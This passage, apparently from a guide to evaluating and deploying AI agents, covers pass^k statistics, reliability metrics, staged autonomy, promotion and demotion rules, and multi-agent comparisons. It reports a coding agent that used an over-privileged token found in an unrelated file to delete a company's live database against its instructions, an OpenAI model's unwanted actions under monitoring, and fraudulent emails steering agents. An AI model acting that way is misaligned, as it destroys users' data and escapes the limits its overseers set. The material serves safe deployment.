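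Both calculations assume that the cases are independent. If 60 of the 200 invoices come from one supplier and the agent misreads that supplier's layout, the errors are correlated, and the interval understates the uncertainty.

Repeated runs create a similar trap. Running the 200 invoices five times produces 1,000 results, but the office has still tested only 200 invoices. Milletarì and Kundu give a formula that separates the two sources of uncertainty. With M tasks and N runs of each, the variance of the average score is

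τ²/M + q/(NM)

where τ² measures how much the true success rate differs between tasks, and q measures the randomness within a task (the average of p(1 − p), where p is a task's success rate). More runs shrink only the second term. More tasks shrink both.

In a simulated example with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, the average score was 48%, with a correct standard error of 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 results as 400 separate tasks gave a standard error of 2.5 points, which made the measurement look almost three times as precise as it was. An office that can do 1,000 test runs and wants to estimate its weekly error rate should therefore test 1,000 different invoices once each. Repeated runs are useful for checking whether the agent handles the same invoice the same way each time.

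### Repeated attempts at the same case

Pass@k is the probability that an agent succeeds at least once in k attempts at the same task. It suits work where someone can recognise a good answer and discard the rest, as when a programmer tests several versions of a bug fix. Pass^k, which is easily confused with it, is the probability that all k attempts succeed. This measure is better when each attempt takes effect, such as when an agent answers customers who ask the same question.

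If an agent succeeds 90% of the time on every task, and its attempts are independent, the probability that eight attempts at a task all succeed (pass^8) is 0.9⁸, or 43%. The probability that at least one succeeds (pass@8) is almost 100%. An agent that always succeeds on 90% of tasks and never succeeds on the other 10% has the same 90% average, but its pass^8 and pass@8 are both 90%.

These two agents need different treatment. When an agent always fails on the same tasks, the team may be able to identify what those tasks have in common, such as handwriting, and the office can send those invoices to a clerk. With the other agent, the team can't tell from an invoice whether the attempt will fail. But the agents differ in how they perform on repeats of the same task. If eight different invoices arrive at random, each agent has the same 43% chance of getting all of them right. An office that reads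 each invoice once should look mainly at the average, and use pass^k to learn whether an agent fails on the same tasks each time or at random.

To estimate pass^k, the team runs each task more than k times. If eight of ten runs succeed, 56 of the 252 possible sets of five runs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^5 is 22%. Raising the observed 80% success rate to the fifth power gives 33%, but this shortcut overestimates pass^5 on average. Milletarì and Kundu also stress that the team has to calculate pass^k for each task before averaging. Starting from the overall average would erase the difference between the two agents above.

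*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) traces pass@k to 2021 work on code generation. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in 2024 and found that GPT-4o, then a leading model, succeeded on fewer than half of their tasks and had a pass^8 below 25% on the retail tasks. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports the retail figures as 61% for one attempt and 25% for eight, but labels the second figure pass@8. That label must be a mistake, since more attempts can never lower pass@k.

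Those results are old, but much stronger models still succeed once far more often than they succeed repeatedly. Li and colleagues gave each agent 20 attempts at each of their 507 tasks, which cover retail, travel, insurance and internal support. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.50% of attempts and had a pass^20 of 47.53%. Kimi-K3 was about nine points behind on single attempts, at 57.37%, but 30 points behind on pass^20, at 17.60%. If Claude Opus 5 had the same chance of success on every task, its pass^20 would have been far below 1%. So on many tasks it must resemble the second invented agent, with a large group that it completes every time. The tasks use made-up records and a cooperative simulated customer, so the percentages don't transfer to a real office.

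An agent can get similar results on every attempt and still be unreliable, because the results may all be bad. *ChiProgramBench* (2026) tests whether agents can work out what a circuit does by experimenting on its pins, then rebuild it. GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max had small differences between their two attempts only because both attempts scored close to zero. With guidance about the circuit's function, GPT-6 Astra passed both attempts on 38.9% of the tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 on 33.3%, a difference of only one circuit out of 18.

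Repeated runs also help when a team compares two versions of an agent. Milletarì and Kundu tested a Qwen model before and after extra training on business tasks. Its average success rate on 104 banking support tasks rose from 47.9% to 62.4%. The observed rate rose on 69 of the tasks but fell on 28. Some of those changes were noise, because a success rate measured over a limited number of runs varies by chance. Comparing the versions task by task, with enough runs to separate real changes from chance, shows whether the new version has become worse at any task.

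### Reliability beyond the success rate

An agent can succeed consistently on a fixed test and still fail when a tool times out or someone rewords a request. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws on aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields to divide reliability into four dimensions, measured with twelve metrics.

| Dimension | What the researchers measured | A test in the invented office |
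|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs give the same outcome, take similar actions and use similar resources | Read the same invoice five times |
| Robustness | How much accuracy falls after tool faults, changed data formats or reworded instructions | Make the supplier lookup fail, or change its date format |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results | Compare its confidence on correct and incorrect invoices |
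| Safety | How often it breaks set rules, and how serious the violations are | Count wrong bank accounts separately from wrong dates |

One measure of outcome consistency for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. It equals 1 if every run succeeds or every run fails, and 0 if half succeed. An agent that succeeds in four of five runs scores only 0.36. Because an agent that always fails also scores 1, the measure is useful only alongside the success rate.

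Predictability has two parts, calibration and discrimination. An agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so it is right in 80% of the cases where it states 80% confidence. It discriminates well if it states higher confidence on the cases it gets right than on the ones it gets wrong. An invoice agent that states 97% confidence on every invoice and is right on 97% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help the clerk find the 3% it got wrong.

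Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released over about two years, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They ran each model five times on each of the 165 general research tasks in GAIA and 26 airline tasks from Yao and colleagues' test. Accuracy rose substantially over the period, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and barely visible gains on GAIA. Models that could solve a task often failed to solve it every time, and smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones.

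Most models coped well with tool faults and changed formats, but many remained sensitive to reworded instructions, which is odd because rewording seems a smaller disturbance than a broken tool. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination generally improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, so a team can't assume that an agent will be less confident when it is wrong.

As long as agents make mistakes, reliability needs to be measured separately from accuracy, because two agents with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways. Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent that is always right would not need separate reliability measures, but they argue that current agents are far from that.

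The size of the reliability gap is less certain. The overall score weights consistency, robustness and predictability equally, and different weights could change the trend. The researchers used one harness per benchmark, and a language model judged the safety violations. They turned off randomness in the models' output where they could, so agents in ordinary use may be less consistent than those tested. The airline set was small because earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the original 50 tasks. Removing those tasks raised measured accuracy and especially improved calibration, because an agent that is confidently right looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong.

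Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of the overall score because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster in the other 1%. On the airline tasks, the most common violations were incorrect charges and refunds. The invoice office also needs a separate limit for each kind of error, because a wrong payment is much harder to undo than a wrong date. How strict those limits should be depends on how much the agent may do before a clerk checks its work.

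## Widening the agent's task and its permissions

Suppose the example office's agent now reads invoices from known suppliers well, and a clerk approves every draft. The office can widen the agent's work in four ways. It can add new kinds of input, such as credit notes. It can add steps, such as matching each invoice with a purchase order. It can give the agent more tools and data, such as the delivery records. Or it can let the agent act without a clerk approving each draft first.

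An agent's task and its permissions can be widened separately, though people often treat them as one thing because a more capable agent tends to get both together. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) separates the actions open to an agent from how far its developers let it work without its user. For example, an agent whose only tool is a calculator can run all day unsupervised, while one with many tools may have to ask before every action. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) applies a similar distinction to companies. It defines an agent's allowed autonomy by how much accountability the organisation will accept for what the agent does, which can't be determined from a test score.

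Changing one thing at a time makes a new failure easier to trace. Suppose the office adds credit notes, opens its email to the agent and stops reviewing small invoices in the same week, and errors rise from 1% to 4%. Any of the changes could be responsible, and the office has dropped some of the reviews that would have shown what went wrong. If it adds only credit notes, the team can score them separately. Errors confined to credit notes probably come from the new input, while new errors on ordinary invoices suggest that the added instructions have broken work the agent used to do correctly. The team therefore needs to keep the old version and rerun the old test cases after each change.

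Making one change at a time is slower, and it can miss problems that arise only when two changes combine. For example, access to email may do no harm while a clerk reviews every draft, but once the agent saves entries by itself, a fraudster's email could cause it to alter a record without anyone looking. The office should test the email tool again before it removes the review. Some changes have to go together, since an agent can't match invoices to purchase orders it can't read. The office can then add the matching step and the tool it requires at the same time, but leave the approvals as they are.

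### Four stages of freedom

At the first stage, the agent only suggests an entry, and a clerk types it in. At the second, the agent saves an entry after a clerk approves it. At the third, it saves entries by itself, except for invoices flagged for a clerk. At the last stage, it saves every entry, and a clerk audits a sample afterwards. Different parts of a job can stay at different stages. For example, the office might let the agent enter routine invoices by itself but never let it release a payment without approval.

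Scales like this are much older than language models. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, set out ten levels of automation for remotely controlled undersea vehicles. At the lower levels, the computer offers options or recommends one. At level five it carries out its choice if a person approves, at level six it gives the person notice and time to stop it, and at level seven it does the whole job and then reports. At level ten the computer decides whether to act and whether to tell anyone. Feng and colleagues use five levels, each named after the role the user keeps: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer.

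| Stage in the invented office | Nearest level in Sheridan and Verplank | Nearest role in Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The agent suggests an entry and a clerk types it | 2 to 4: the computer offers or recommends | Operator: the user directs the work |
| The agent saves an entry after a clerk approves it | 5: the computer acts if a person approves | Operator: the agent does nothing without the user's agreement |
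| The agent saves entries unless something flags the invoice | 7 for ordinary invoices, 5 for flagged ones | Approver: the user deals only with obstacles and consequential actions |
| The agent saves every entry and a clerk audits a sample | 7 or 8: the computer acts, then reports always or on request | Observer: the user can watch the agent or switch it off |

The matches are rough, and the role names can mislead. A clerk who approves every entry is an operator in this scheme, because an approver sees only the exceptions. The table omits the collaborator and consultant roles because they describe a person and an agent planning work together. Joint planning suits an invoice less well than it suits Feng and colleagues' example, a research report on the economic effects of generative AI. Their observer has less control than the office's auditor, who can correct an entry and have the agent's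 instructions changed.

The 1978 scale has a different limitation, which is that it gives one level to the whole relationship between person and computer, but an agent may need several. According to the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), later researchers refined the scale into a model with types of automation as well as levels. An office can apply that idea by letting the agent look up anything in the purchase orders while a clerk still approves what it saves.

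The third stage depends on accurate flags. Feng and colleagues say it is an open question how an agent can reliably determine when to seek approval. Since an agent's stated confidence is a weak guide, ordinary code should set most of the flags, for example when an invoice has new bank details, no order number or an unusually large total.

The office can test its flagging rules on invoices that clerks have already checked. Suppose the agent got ten of 1,000 wrong, and the rules would have flagged 150 invoices, including seven of those ten. The remaining 850 would have gone through with three errors, or about 0.35%. That is the error rate to judge at this stage, because nobody will look at those invoices before the agent saves them. Stricter rules would catch more errors but give the clerks more to review.

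### A written promotion rule

The example office decides when the agent may save entries without approval before it sees the results, as it did with the definition of a correct invoice. The agent must first process a new random sample of unflagged invoices. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its success rate must exceed 98%, and a named manager must read the failures and sign off.

If the agent gets 594 of 600 invoices right, it scores 99% but fails, because the lower bound (using the Wilson method, as before) is 97.8%. If it gets 990 of 1,000 right, it has the same score but passes, because the lower bound is 98.2%. The larger sample makes luck a less likely explanation for the result. Under this rule the agent can make at most five errors in 600 invoices, or 11 in 1,000.

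The rule will hold back some good agents. One that is truly right 99% of the time would pass a test of 600 invoices less than half the time, a test of 1,000 about 70% of the time, and a test of 2,000 about 95% of the time. In return, an agent that is right only 98% of the time has about a 2% chance of passing a test of 1,000. That protection disappears if the office keeps retesting until the agent passes. With a new sample of 1,000 every week, the weaker agent would have a nearly one in five chance of passing at least once in ten weeks. The rule should therefore state the sample size and how soon the office may try again.

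Published promotion rules tend to be less explicit about uncertainty. In *The Digital Apprentice*, Weber and Taneja (2026) propose promoting an agent separately for each skill. The share of its outputs that a person had to correct must be below a set limit and lower than it was three evaluation periods earlier. If the company has a reliable automatic scorer, enough outputs must also pass it. A person must then authorise the promotion.

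The rule requires improvement, so, oddly, an agent that needed no corrections in either period can't qualify. It also uses the raw correction rate, so an agent could pass a short period by luck. Weber and Taneja are more persuasive when they warn that few corrections may only mean that the reviewer has stopped checking carefully. They recommend periodic checks with planted cases. Their small pilot, in which a language model scored the answers, tested how well the system maintained quality when the topics changed, but not whether the rule promotes agents at the right time.

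*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes agents already in use to repair faults in Microsoft's Azure network. To gain more freedom, an agent must meet set thresholds for a minimum period on several measures, including its success rate, how often it takes unnecessary action and how often engineers overrule it. Malik reports that the system resolves over 90% of well-understood faults by itself and makes unnecessary repairs in less than 5% of cases. But he gives neither the thresholds nor the number of incidents, so readers can't judge how strict the rule was or how certain the results are.

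### Whether a person should sign

A company in a hurry might drop the manager's signature from the rule and approve the change based on test results alone. Surveys by the technology publication VentureBeat suggest that many companies have considered something similar for changes to live systems. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that 56% of respondents at organisations with autonomous agents either allowed some changes based on automated evaluation alone or were building towards it within a year. The figure had been 75% in July.

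The 56% consists of the 32% that already allowed such changes in August for certain low-risk agents or changes, and the 24% that were working towards it. Another 42% expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future, up from 20% in July.

The August survey had 140 respondents, of whom 16% had no autonomous agents, so the 56% comes from roughly 118 people. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way, and this sample wasn't random, because VentureBeat surveyed its own readers and panel members, who chose to take part. The two months also had different respondents. People with the final say on AI purchases made up 53% of the August sample and 44% of the July one. That difference doesn't explain the whole fall, because the share also dropped among those buyers, from 88% to 61%. But the two groups of buyers could differ in other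 ways, such as company size.

VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (23 July 2026) put the share at two-thirds of 157 enterprises. The figure may include companies without autonomous agents, which would lower it, or it may come from a different group of respondents. Either way, the surveys are weak evidence that companies in general became more cautious within a month.

Another result from August is more useful to someone writing a promotion rule. Of the respondents whose organisations test agents or other language model features before release, 61% said that at least one had passed and then caused a failure that customers noticed in the previous 12 months. Such failures are common among these organisations, but the 61% isn't a failure rate for features, because a company that released 50 features and had one failure counts the same as one whose only feature failed. A manager who reads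 the failures may notice that the sample contained no month-end invoices, which they couldn't tell from the score alone.

### Limits based on the cost of an error

A 98% threshold gives every mistake the same weight. If correcting a wrong date costs the invented office £5 of a clerk's time and a payment to the wrong account costs £4,000, then ten wrong dates a week cost £50 a week, the same as one wrong payment every 80 weeks. At 1,000 invoices a week, that is one wrong payment in 80,000 invoices, and the office can't afford to check enough invoices to measure an error that rare. Even a test of 1,000 invoices with no payments to the wrong account would rule out only rates above about 0.3%, or three a week.

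When errors are expensive, the office has to limit the damage as well as measure the agent. It could let the agent save entries by itself only for invoices under £2,000. It would also need a daily cap on the total, because 100 invoices of £1,900 come to £190,000. Malik describes similar limits on the Azure network. Agents can work only on devices in their assigned area, and the system restricts how often they act and how many devices they affect at once. Before a repair, the system estimates which services and customers a failed repair would affect, and it sends the case to an engineer if the damage could exceed a set limit.

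How easily someone can undo an action matters too. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes standing permissions for routine, low-stakes tasks with reversible results, and permissions that adapt to the risk when the stakes are high. In the invented office, the agent could search the purchase orders without approval but would need approval every time it changed a supplier's bank account, however well it had scored on reading invoices.

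### Permissions enforced outside the model

These limits protect the office only if the agent can't exceed them. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) reports that on 24 April 2026 an agent working on a routine task deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses.

PocketOS founder Jer Crane published his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, about 30 hours after the incident. Cursor's coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a copy of a system where developers try out changes. It found a credential that didn't match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. To do that it needed an API token, a string of characters that gives software access to an online service, and it found one in an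 unrelated file.

Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. He writes that he had no idea it could also delete data. The agent sent one request, which within nine seconds deleted the live database and the backups Railway kept in the same volume. The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, customers were arriving to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

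Railway later recovered the data. Mahmoud Abdelwahab gave the company's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion through the API took effect at once. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to the API. Abdelwahab confirmed that the token gave access to the whole account. He said that tokens with narrower access existed, but admitted that Railway's process for creating tokens hadn't made the choice obvious.

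Crane's post, written before the recovery, claims that Railway offered no way to restrict a token, while Abdelwahab describes tokens limited to a workspace, a project or an environment. The accounts differ partly because Crane also wanted limits on operations, so that a token for managing domains couldn't delete anything. Both men had interests to defend, since Crane had contacted lawyers and Railway was answering public criticism. But they agree that the agent found a token with far more access than its task required and that Railway's API carried out the deletion immediately.

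The agent's "confession", a list of the rules it had broken that it gave when Crane asked it why, is weaker evidence of the cause than Crane suggests, because a model can write a plausible explanation of an action whatever led to it. More importantly, by Crane's account, the agent's instructions already prohibited destructive commands that the user hadn't requested. Instructions make some requests less likely, but they can't stop a request once the model has made it. Crane concludes that the services that receive an agent's requests must enforce the limits, and that a dangerous operation should need a confirmation that the agent can't supply.

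The case also shows that an agent with a narrow task can have wide permissions. PocketOS's agent could run commands and read files on a developer's computer, so in practice it could use any working credential stored there. The remedy is least privilege, an old rule in computer security that each person or program should have only the access it needs for its work.

In the invented office, the agent would have its own account, which could read purchase orders and supplier records and save draft entries. It couldn't delete anything, change a bank account or release a payment. The harness would hold the credentials and attach them to permitted requests, so there would be no password file for the agent to find. Clerks would approve through a separate login, and the test system would contain no credentials for the live one. Before the agent starts work, someone should sign in with its account and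 try each forbidden action to check that the system refuses it.

Least privilege has drawbacks. It takes time to set up, and an agent without access to email can't find the message that explains a price change. It also doesn't stop an agent from using a permitted tool on the wrong record, so Abdelwahab goes too far in saying that agents can't "go rogue" when they use another of Railway's connections, which offers only a fixed set of tools. The office therefore also needs a way to undo the agent's permitted actions, and backups that the agent's account can't reach.

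### Retesting and demotion

A test result applies to the agent and the conditions that the team tested. Feng and colleagues propose certificates that state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. A certificate would lapse if the developer changed the model, instructions, tools or environment, although renewal could be quicker after a minor change. The invented office should treat a new kind of input as a change of environment. Even a reworded instruction can matter, so it's hard to know in advance which changes are minor. The office should therefore rerun its automated tests after every change, and ask clerks to check a new sample after the larger ones.

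A new model needs particular care because people expect it to be better. It may well be better on average but worse on one supplier's layout. The office can run the new model in shadow mode beside the old one. If the provider has withdrawn the old model, a clerk should approve each of the new model's entries at first.

Relaxed permissions need a test even if the agent itself stays the same. Under the criterion in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a change must pass the promotion test if it allows at least one consequential request that the old limits would have blocked. Raising the invoice limit from £2,000 to £5,000 or dropping one of the flags would count.

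An agent can also get worse when nobody at the office has changed anything, for instance when a large supplier redesigns its invoices. After promotion, clerks could check 100 random entries a week and restore approvals if they find five or more errors. With a true error rate of 1%, they would find that many by chance about once every five or six years. If the rate jumped to 5%, the check would catch it in the first week 56% of the time and within two weeks 81% of the time. Clerks should restore approvals immediately if they find even one wrong bank account.

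Demotion can reasonably be quicker than promotion. Restoring approvals by mistake wastes some of the clerks' time, while leaving a faulty agent at work produces errors that someone has to find and correct. Weber and Taneja make demotion automatic and require the agent to meet the full promotion rule before it regains its autonomy. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* suggests a waiting period, so that an agent near the threshold isn't promoted and demoted every week. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for coding agents, grants autonomy separately for each class of task and withdraws it automatically if, for example, a model upgrade pushes an error measure past its limit. Malik's system also demotes an agent only for the type of fault it is getting wrong, but can return all its agents to giving advice if failures rise everywhere.

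Someone must still be able to do the work when the agent fails. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports an experiment with a simulated control task in which people who no longer carried out the task themselves recovered less well when the automation failed. An office that has widened its agent's permissions might still have each clerk enter a few invoices by hand every week.

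OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a general-purpose model that the company designed to work by itself for very long periods. During limited, monitored use inside the company, the model took unwanted actions that existing tests hadn't revealed. OpenAI paused access to it and later restored part of the model's freedom.

The company then turned the failures it had seen into new tests. Its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, so it trained the model to remember them better. It also added a monitor that examines the whole session, because actions that each look acceptable can together lead to an outcome that nobody would approve. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. The company also gave users a better view of what the model had done.

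Before restoring limited internal access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and by OpenAI's own assessment, the ones they missed were of low severity. OpenAI published no rates, and the model didn't necessarily repeat its earlier actions in a replay, so the result is weak evidence of how well the safeguards would catch new kinds of failure.

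The invented office could follow the same order if its agent began to misread credit notes. It would first have a clerk approve every credit note again, then add the misread ones to the test set and correct the agent. The agent would have to pass the new test cases and meet the original promotion rule on a fresh sample of credit notes before it could save any without a clerk's approval.

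## Deciding whether several agents will do better than one

Several agents can do better than one when a job splits into independent parts, or when one part has to stay separate from the rest. Otherwise they usually cost more without doing better. To find out whether several agents suit a particular job, a team has to compare them with a good single agent that is allowed as much computation. Many published gains from adding agents shrink or disappear in such comparisons.

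### Reasons to divide the work

The most obvious reason to use several agents is parallel search. For a large disputed bill, for example, one subagent can read the contract while another reads the delivery records. *When to use multi-agent systems (and when not to)*, a guide from Anthropic dated January 2026, gives thoroughness rather than speed as the main benefit. Several agents often take longer than one because they do much more computation in total.

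Separate contexts can also help, because a model's answers may get worse as its context fills with irrelevant material. In Anthropic's example, a customer service agent diagnosing a fault looks up an order, which adds more than 2,000 tokens of order history to its context. (Tokens here are the word fragments that a model reads and writes, and providers charge for them. They are unrelated to the access token in the PocketOS case.) If a subagent reads the history instead, it can return a summary of 50 to 100 tokens.

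Some parts of a job need different tools or permissions. Anthropic reports that an agent with 20 or more tools often struggles to choose the right one. Permissions can justify splitting the job among agents even if accuracy stays the same. In the invented office, a subagent could read emails from outsiders but have no tool that changes records, so a fraudster's email couldn't make it alter a bank account. The subagent's summary could still pass the fraudster's claim to another agent, so that agent needs limits too.

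A second agent can also check the first agent's work. If it sees only the invoice and the finished entry, it doesn't start from the first agent's reasoning, and it may notice a misread digit that the first agent has relied on for ten steps.

Some of these problems have simpler fixes. The harness can summarise older text, and it can let the model search for tools as it needs them instead of loading every description at the start. Anthropic says that searching for tools this way can cut token use by up to 85%.

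### What dividing the work costs

In Anthropic's tests, multi-agent systems typically used three to ten times as many tokens as single agents on equivalent tasks. Each agent needs its own copy of the background, and the agents write messages to coordinate and summarise their results for each other.

Information gets lost in those messages. In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) gave five copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, different parts of the evidence for a choice among four candidates. After discussing it, they chose correctly 18.2% of the time, which is worse than guessing. A single call to the same model with all the evidence was right 92.5% of the time and used about a thirtieth of the tokens. Every agent mentioned all of its private evidence in only 6% of cases. The task was deliberately hard because the evidence that all five agents shared pointed to the wrong candidate. Larger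 models would probably do better, so the result shows how severe the loss can be rather than its usual size.

Mistakes are also harder to diagnose with several agents. With a single agent, the cause is somewhere in one trace, but with several it could be in any of their traces, in the instructions one agent wrote for another, or in something an agent left out of its summary.

### A fair single-agent baseline

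The single-agent baseline is the score that one agent reaches on the same cases. That agent should have the same model and tools as the multi-agent system, and its instructions should get just as much work. It also needs an equal budget, so if the multi-agent system uses four times the tokens, the single agent could work for longer, or attempt each case four times and give the most common answer.

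Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited nine published studies to see how much the choice of baseline matters. In one of them, Choi and colleagues tested debate, in which several copies of a model read each other's answers and revise their own. Averaged over 14 pairs of models and tests, a debate among five copies was right 71.5% of the time, compared with 67.0% for a single attempt. A majority vote among the five copies' first answers was right 74.7% of the time, and it took less computation because it skipped the debate.

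In the audit, multi-agent systems beat a single attempt in 123 comparisons that also had a baseline combining several attempts. Against that stronger baseline, 53 of the 123 advantages disappeared, and most of those 53 had been small enough to be due to chance. When the baseline combined several attempts or had a matched budget, the multi-agent systems scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average. That average isn't an estimate for multi-agent systems in general, because six of the nine studies were themselves sceptical audits.

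Under the audit's rule, which any team can use, a gain from adding agents counts only if the single agent had at least as much compute. A multi-agent system's failure to beat a single agent that had less compute also counts, since more compute would probably only have helped the single agent.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning Under Equal Thinking* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared one agent with several multi-agent designs on questions that require combining several facts. All had the same budget of thinking tokens, the text a model writes while reasoning towards an answer. The single agents did as well or better. Tran and Kiela explain this with the data processing inequality, a theorem which implies that passing information along can't add anything about the answer that wasn't in the original material. An agent that made perfect use of all the material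 would therefore lose something if it had to rely on other agents' summaries.

Real models don't use their context perfectly, so Tran and Kiela predict that several agents become competitive when a single agent uses its context badly, or when the agents are allowed to use more compute. Both conditions are common in long searches, so their result doesn't rule out multi-agent systems there.

Equal budgets are harder to arrange for agents that act, because an office can't send a supplier four letters and keep the best one. It would have to let the agent draft four letters, then choose one to send, and count that choice toward the budget.

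### Cognition and Anthropic in June 2025

Two companies that sell agents published apparently opposite advice within a day of each other. Writing for Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, Yan (2025) argued in *Don't Build Multi-Agents* that parallel agents are fragile because each makes decisions without knowing what the others have decided.

His example is a copy of the game Flappy Bird, in which the player steers a bird between green pipes. One subagent builds the background and another builds the bird. The background comes out in the style of Super Mario Bros., the bird doesn't move like the one in the game, and a final agent has to combine two parts that don't fit.

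Giving both subagents the original request may not prevent this, because the lead agent has usually learned and decided things since receiving it that affect what it means. Yan therefore recommends sharing full traces. Even then, the bird and the background could clash, because neither subagent can see the other's work in progress. Every action involves unstated decisions, such as a drawing style, and these can conflict. Yan's default is one agent that does everything in sequence. For very long tasks, a separate model can compress the history, though he warns that this is hard to get right.

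Yan supports this with examples and Cognition's experience, not measurements. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), published the next day, reports a measurement favouring several agents.

Anthropic's system answers research questions by searching the web and a user's connected files. A lead agent plans the research and saves the plan outside its context, because the harness cuts the context off at 200,000 tokens. It then creates subagents, often three to five at once. Each one needs an objective, a format for its answer, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits. The subagents search, assess the results, refine their searches and return their findings. The lead agent waits for all of them before deciding whether to finish or create more subagents. At the end, a separate agent matches the claims in the report to their sources.

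Early versions had the kind of trouble Yan describes. When the lead agent gave its subagents little more instruction than to research the semiconductor shortage, one investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025. Some versions created 50 subagents for a simple question.

On an internal Anthropic test, Claude Opus 4 leading a group of Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. This appears to be a relative gain, so it could mean a rise from 20% to 38% or from 45% to 86%. Anthropic did not publish the scores or the number of questions. In the one example it gave, the task was to find the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500 index. The single agent searched slowly in sequence and failed, while the multi-agent system divided the work and found the answers.

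The system also used far more tokens. Anthropic reports that agents typically use about four times as many tokens as a chat, and multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many as a chat. The multi-agent systems therefore used nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent.

Anthropic doesn't say whether it gave the single agent a matching budget, so the 90.2% may reflect both dividing the work and doing more of it. In Anthropic's analysis of BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. That is a correlation on a different test, so we can't use it to work out how much of the 90.2% came from extra tokens. But Anthropic writes that multi-agent systems work mainly because they help spend enough tokens to solve the problem.

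Anthropic could argue that several agents can use a larger budget than one agent can. A single agent can't easily use four times the budget once its context is full, whereas each subagent starts with an empty context. This is plausible for a search through hundreds of pages. But a single agent could also summarise its notes and carry on, or make several attempts, and Anthropic doesn't report comparing its system with either approach.

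The two companies disagreed less than Yan's title suggests. Yan was mainly concerned with agents that build parts of the same product, while Anthropic's subagents read separate sources and leave the answer to the lead agent. Anthropic also wrote that most coding tasks were a poor fit for several agents because the parts depend on each other too much. Yan called the subagents in Anthropic's Claude Code a sensible design because they usually answered questions and didn't write code.

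### How their advice has changed

Ten months later, Yan (2026) reported in *Multi-Agents* that Cognition was now using several agents successfully, mostly in setups where only one agent writes and the others search, advise or review.

Code review is the clearest case. A reviewing agent finds an average of two bugs in each change Devin writes, and about 58% of them are severe. The review works best when the reviewer hasn't seen Devin's context. Yan thinks that a shorter context helps the model notice details, and that a reviewer without the user's instructions is more likely to question them. Devin then uses those instructions to decide which reported bugs to fix. Yan doesn't give a false alarm rate, or say how many of the bugs Devin would find if it reviewed its own work for as long.

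Cognition also let a cheaper model consult a stronger one on difficult problems. This worked between two strong models, but not well when the cheaper one was too weak to recognise that it needed help. On larger jobs, one Devin can now divide the work among others and coordinate them. This goes further than having a single writer, and Yan admits communication between the agents remains a problem. For example, a subagent that discovers something relevant to another's work doesn't pass it on by default. He considers unstructured networks of agents that negotiate with each other mostly a distraction.

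Anthropic is more cautious in its 2026 guidance than in its 2025 post. It recommends using several agents only to protect an agent's context, search in parallel or specialise. It also warns against dividing work by type, with one agent writing a feature, another writing tests and a third reviewing the code, because information gets lost at each handoff. Work that needs the same context should stay with the same agent. Cognition's separate reviewer is consistent with this advice because a reviewer needs little more than the finished change, and Cognition got better results by leaving out the rest of the context.

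Both companies now offer similar advice. They recommend using extra agents mainly for reading and checking, and being careful about letting several agents make changes. They base this advice on their own products, without a published comparison at equal cost.

### Google's comparison of five designs

Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and MIT compared a single agent with four multi-agent designs more systematically in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025). In the independent design, agents work alone and the system joins their outputs without comparing them. In the centralised design, an orchestrator assigns and combines the work. In the decentralised design, the agents debate. The hybrid design has an orchestrator and also lets agents message each other.

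The latest version covers 260 configurations, each with one model, one design and one of six benchmarks. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the strongest in the main analysis were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Benchmark | Type of work | Single agent's average score | Relative change with several agents, from worst design to best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% to +80.8% |
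| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information on the web | 31.8% | −35% to +9.2% |
| Workbench | Common office tasks | 62.9% | −11% to +5.6% |
| Terminal-Bench | Tasks on a computer's command line | 34.4% | −19.2% to +1.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing software | 52.2% | −14.9% to −2.1% |
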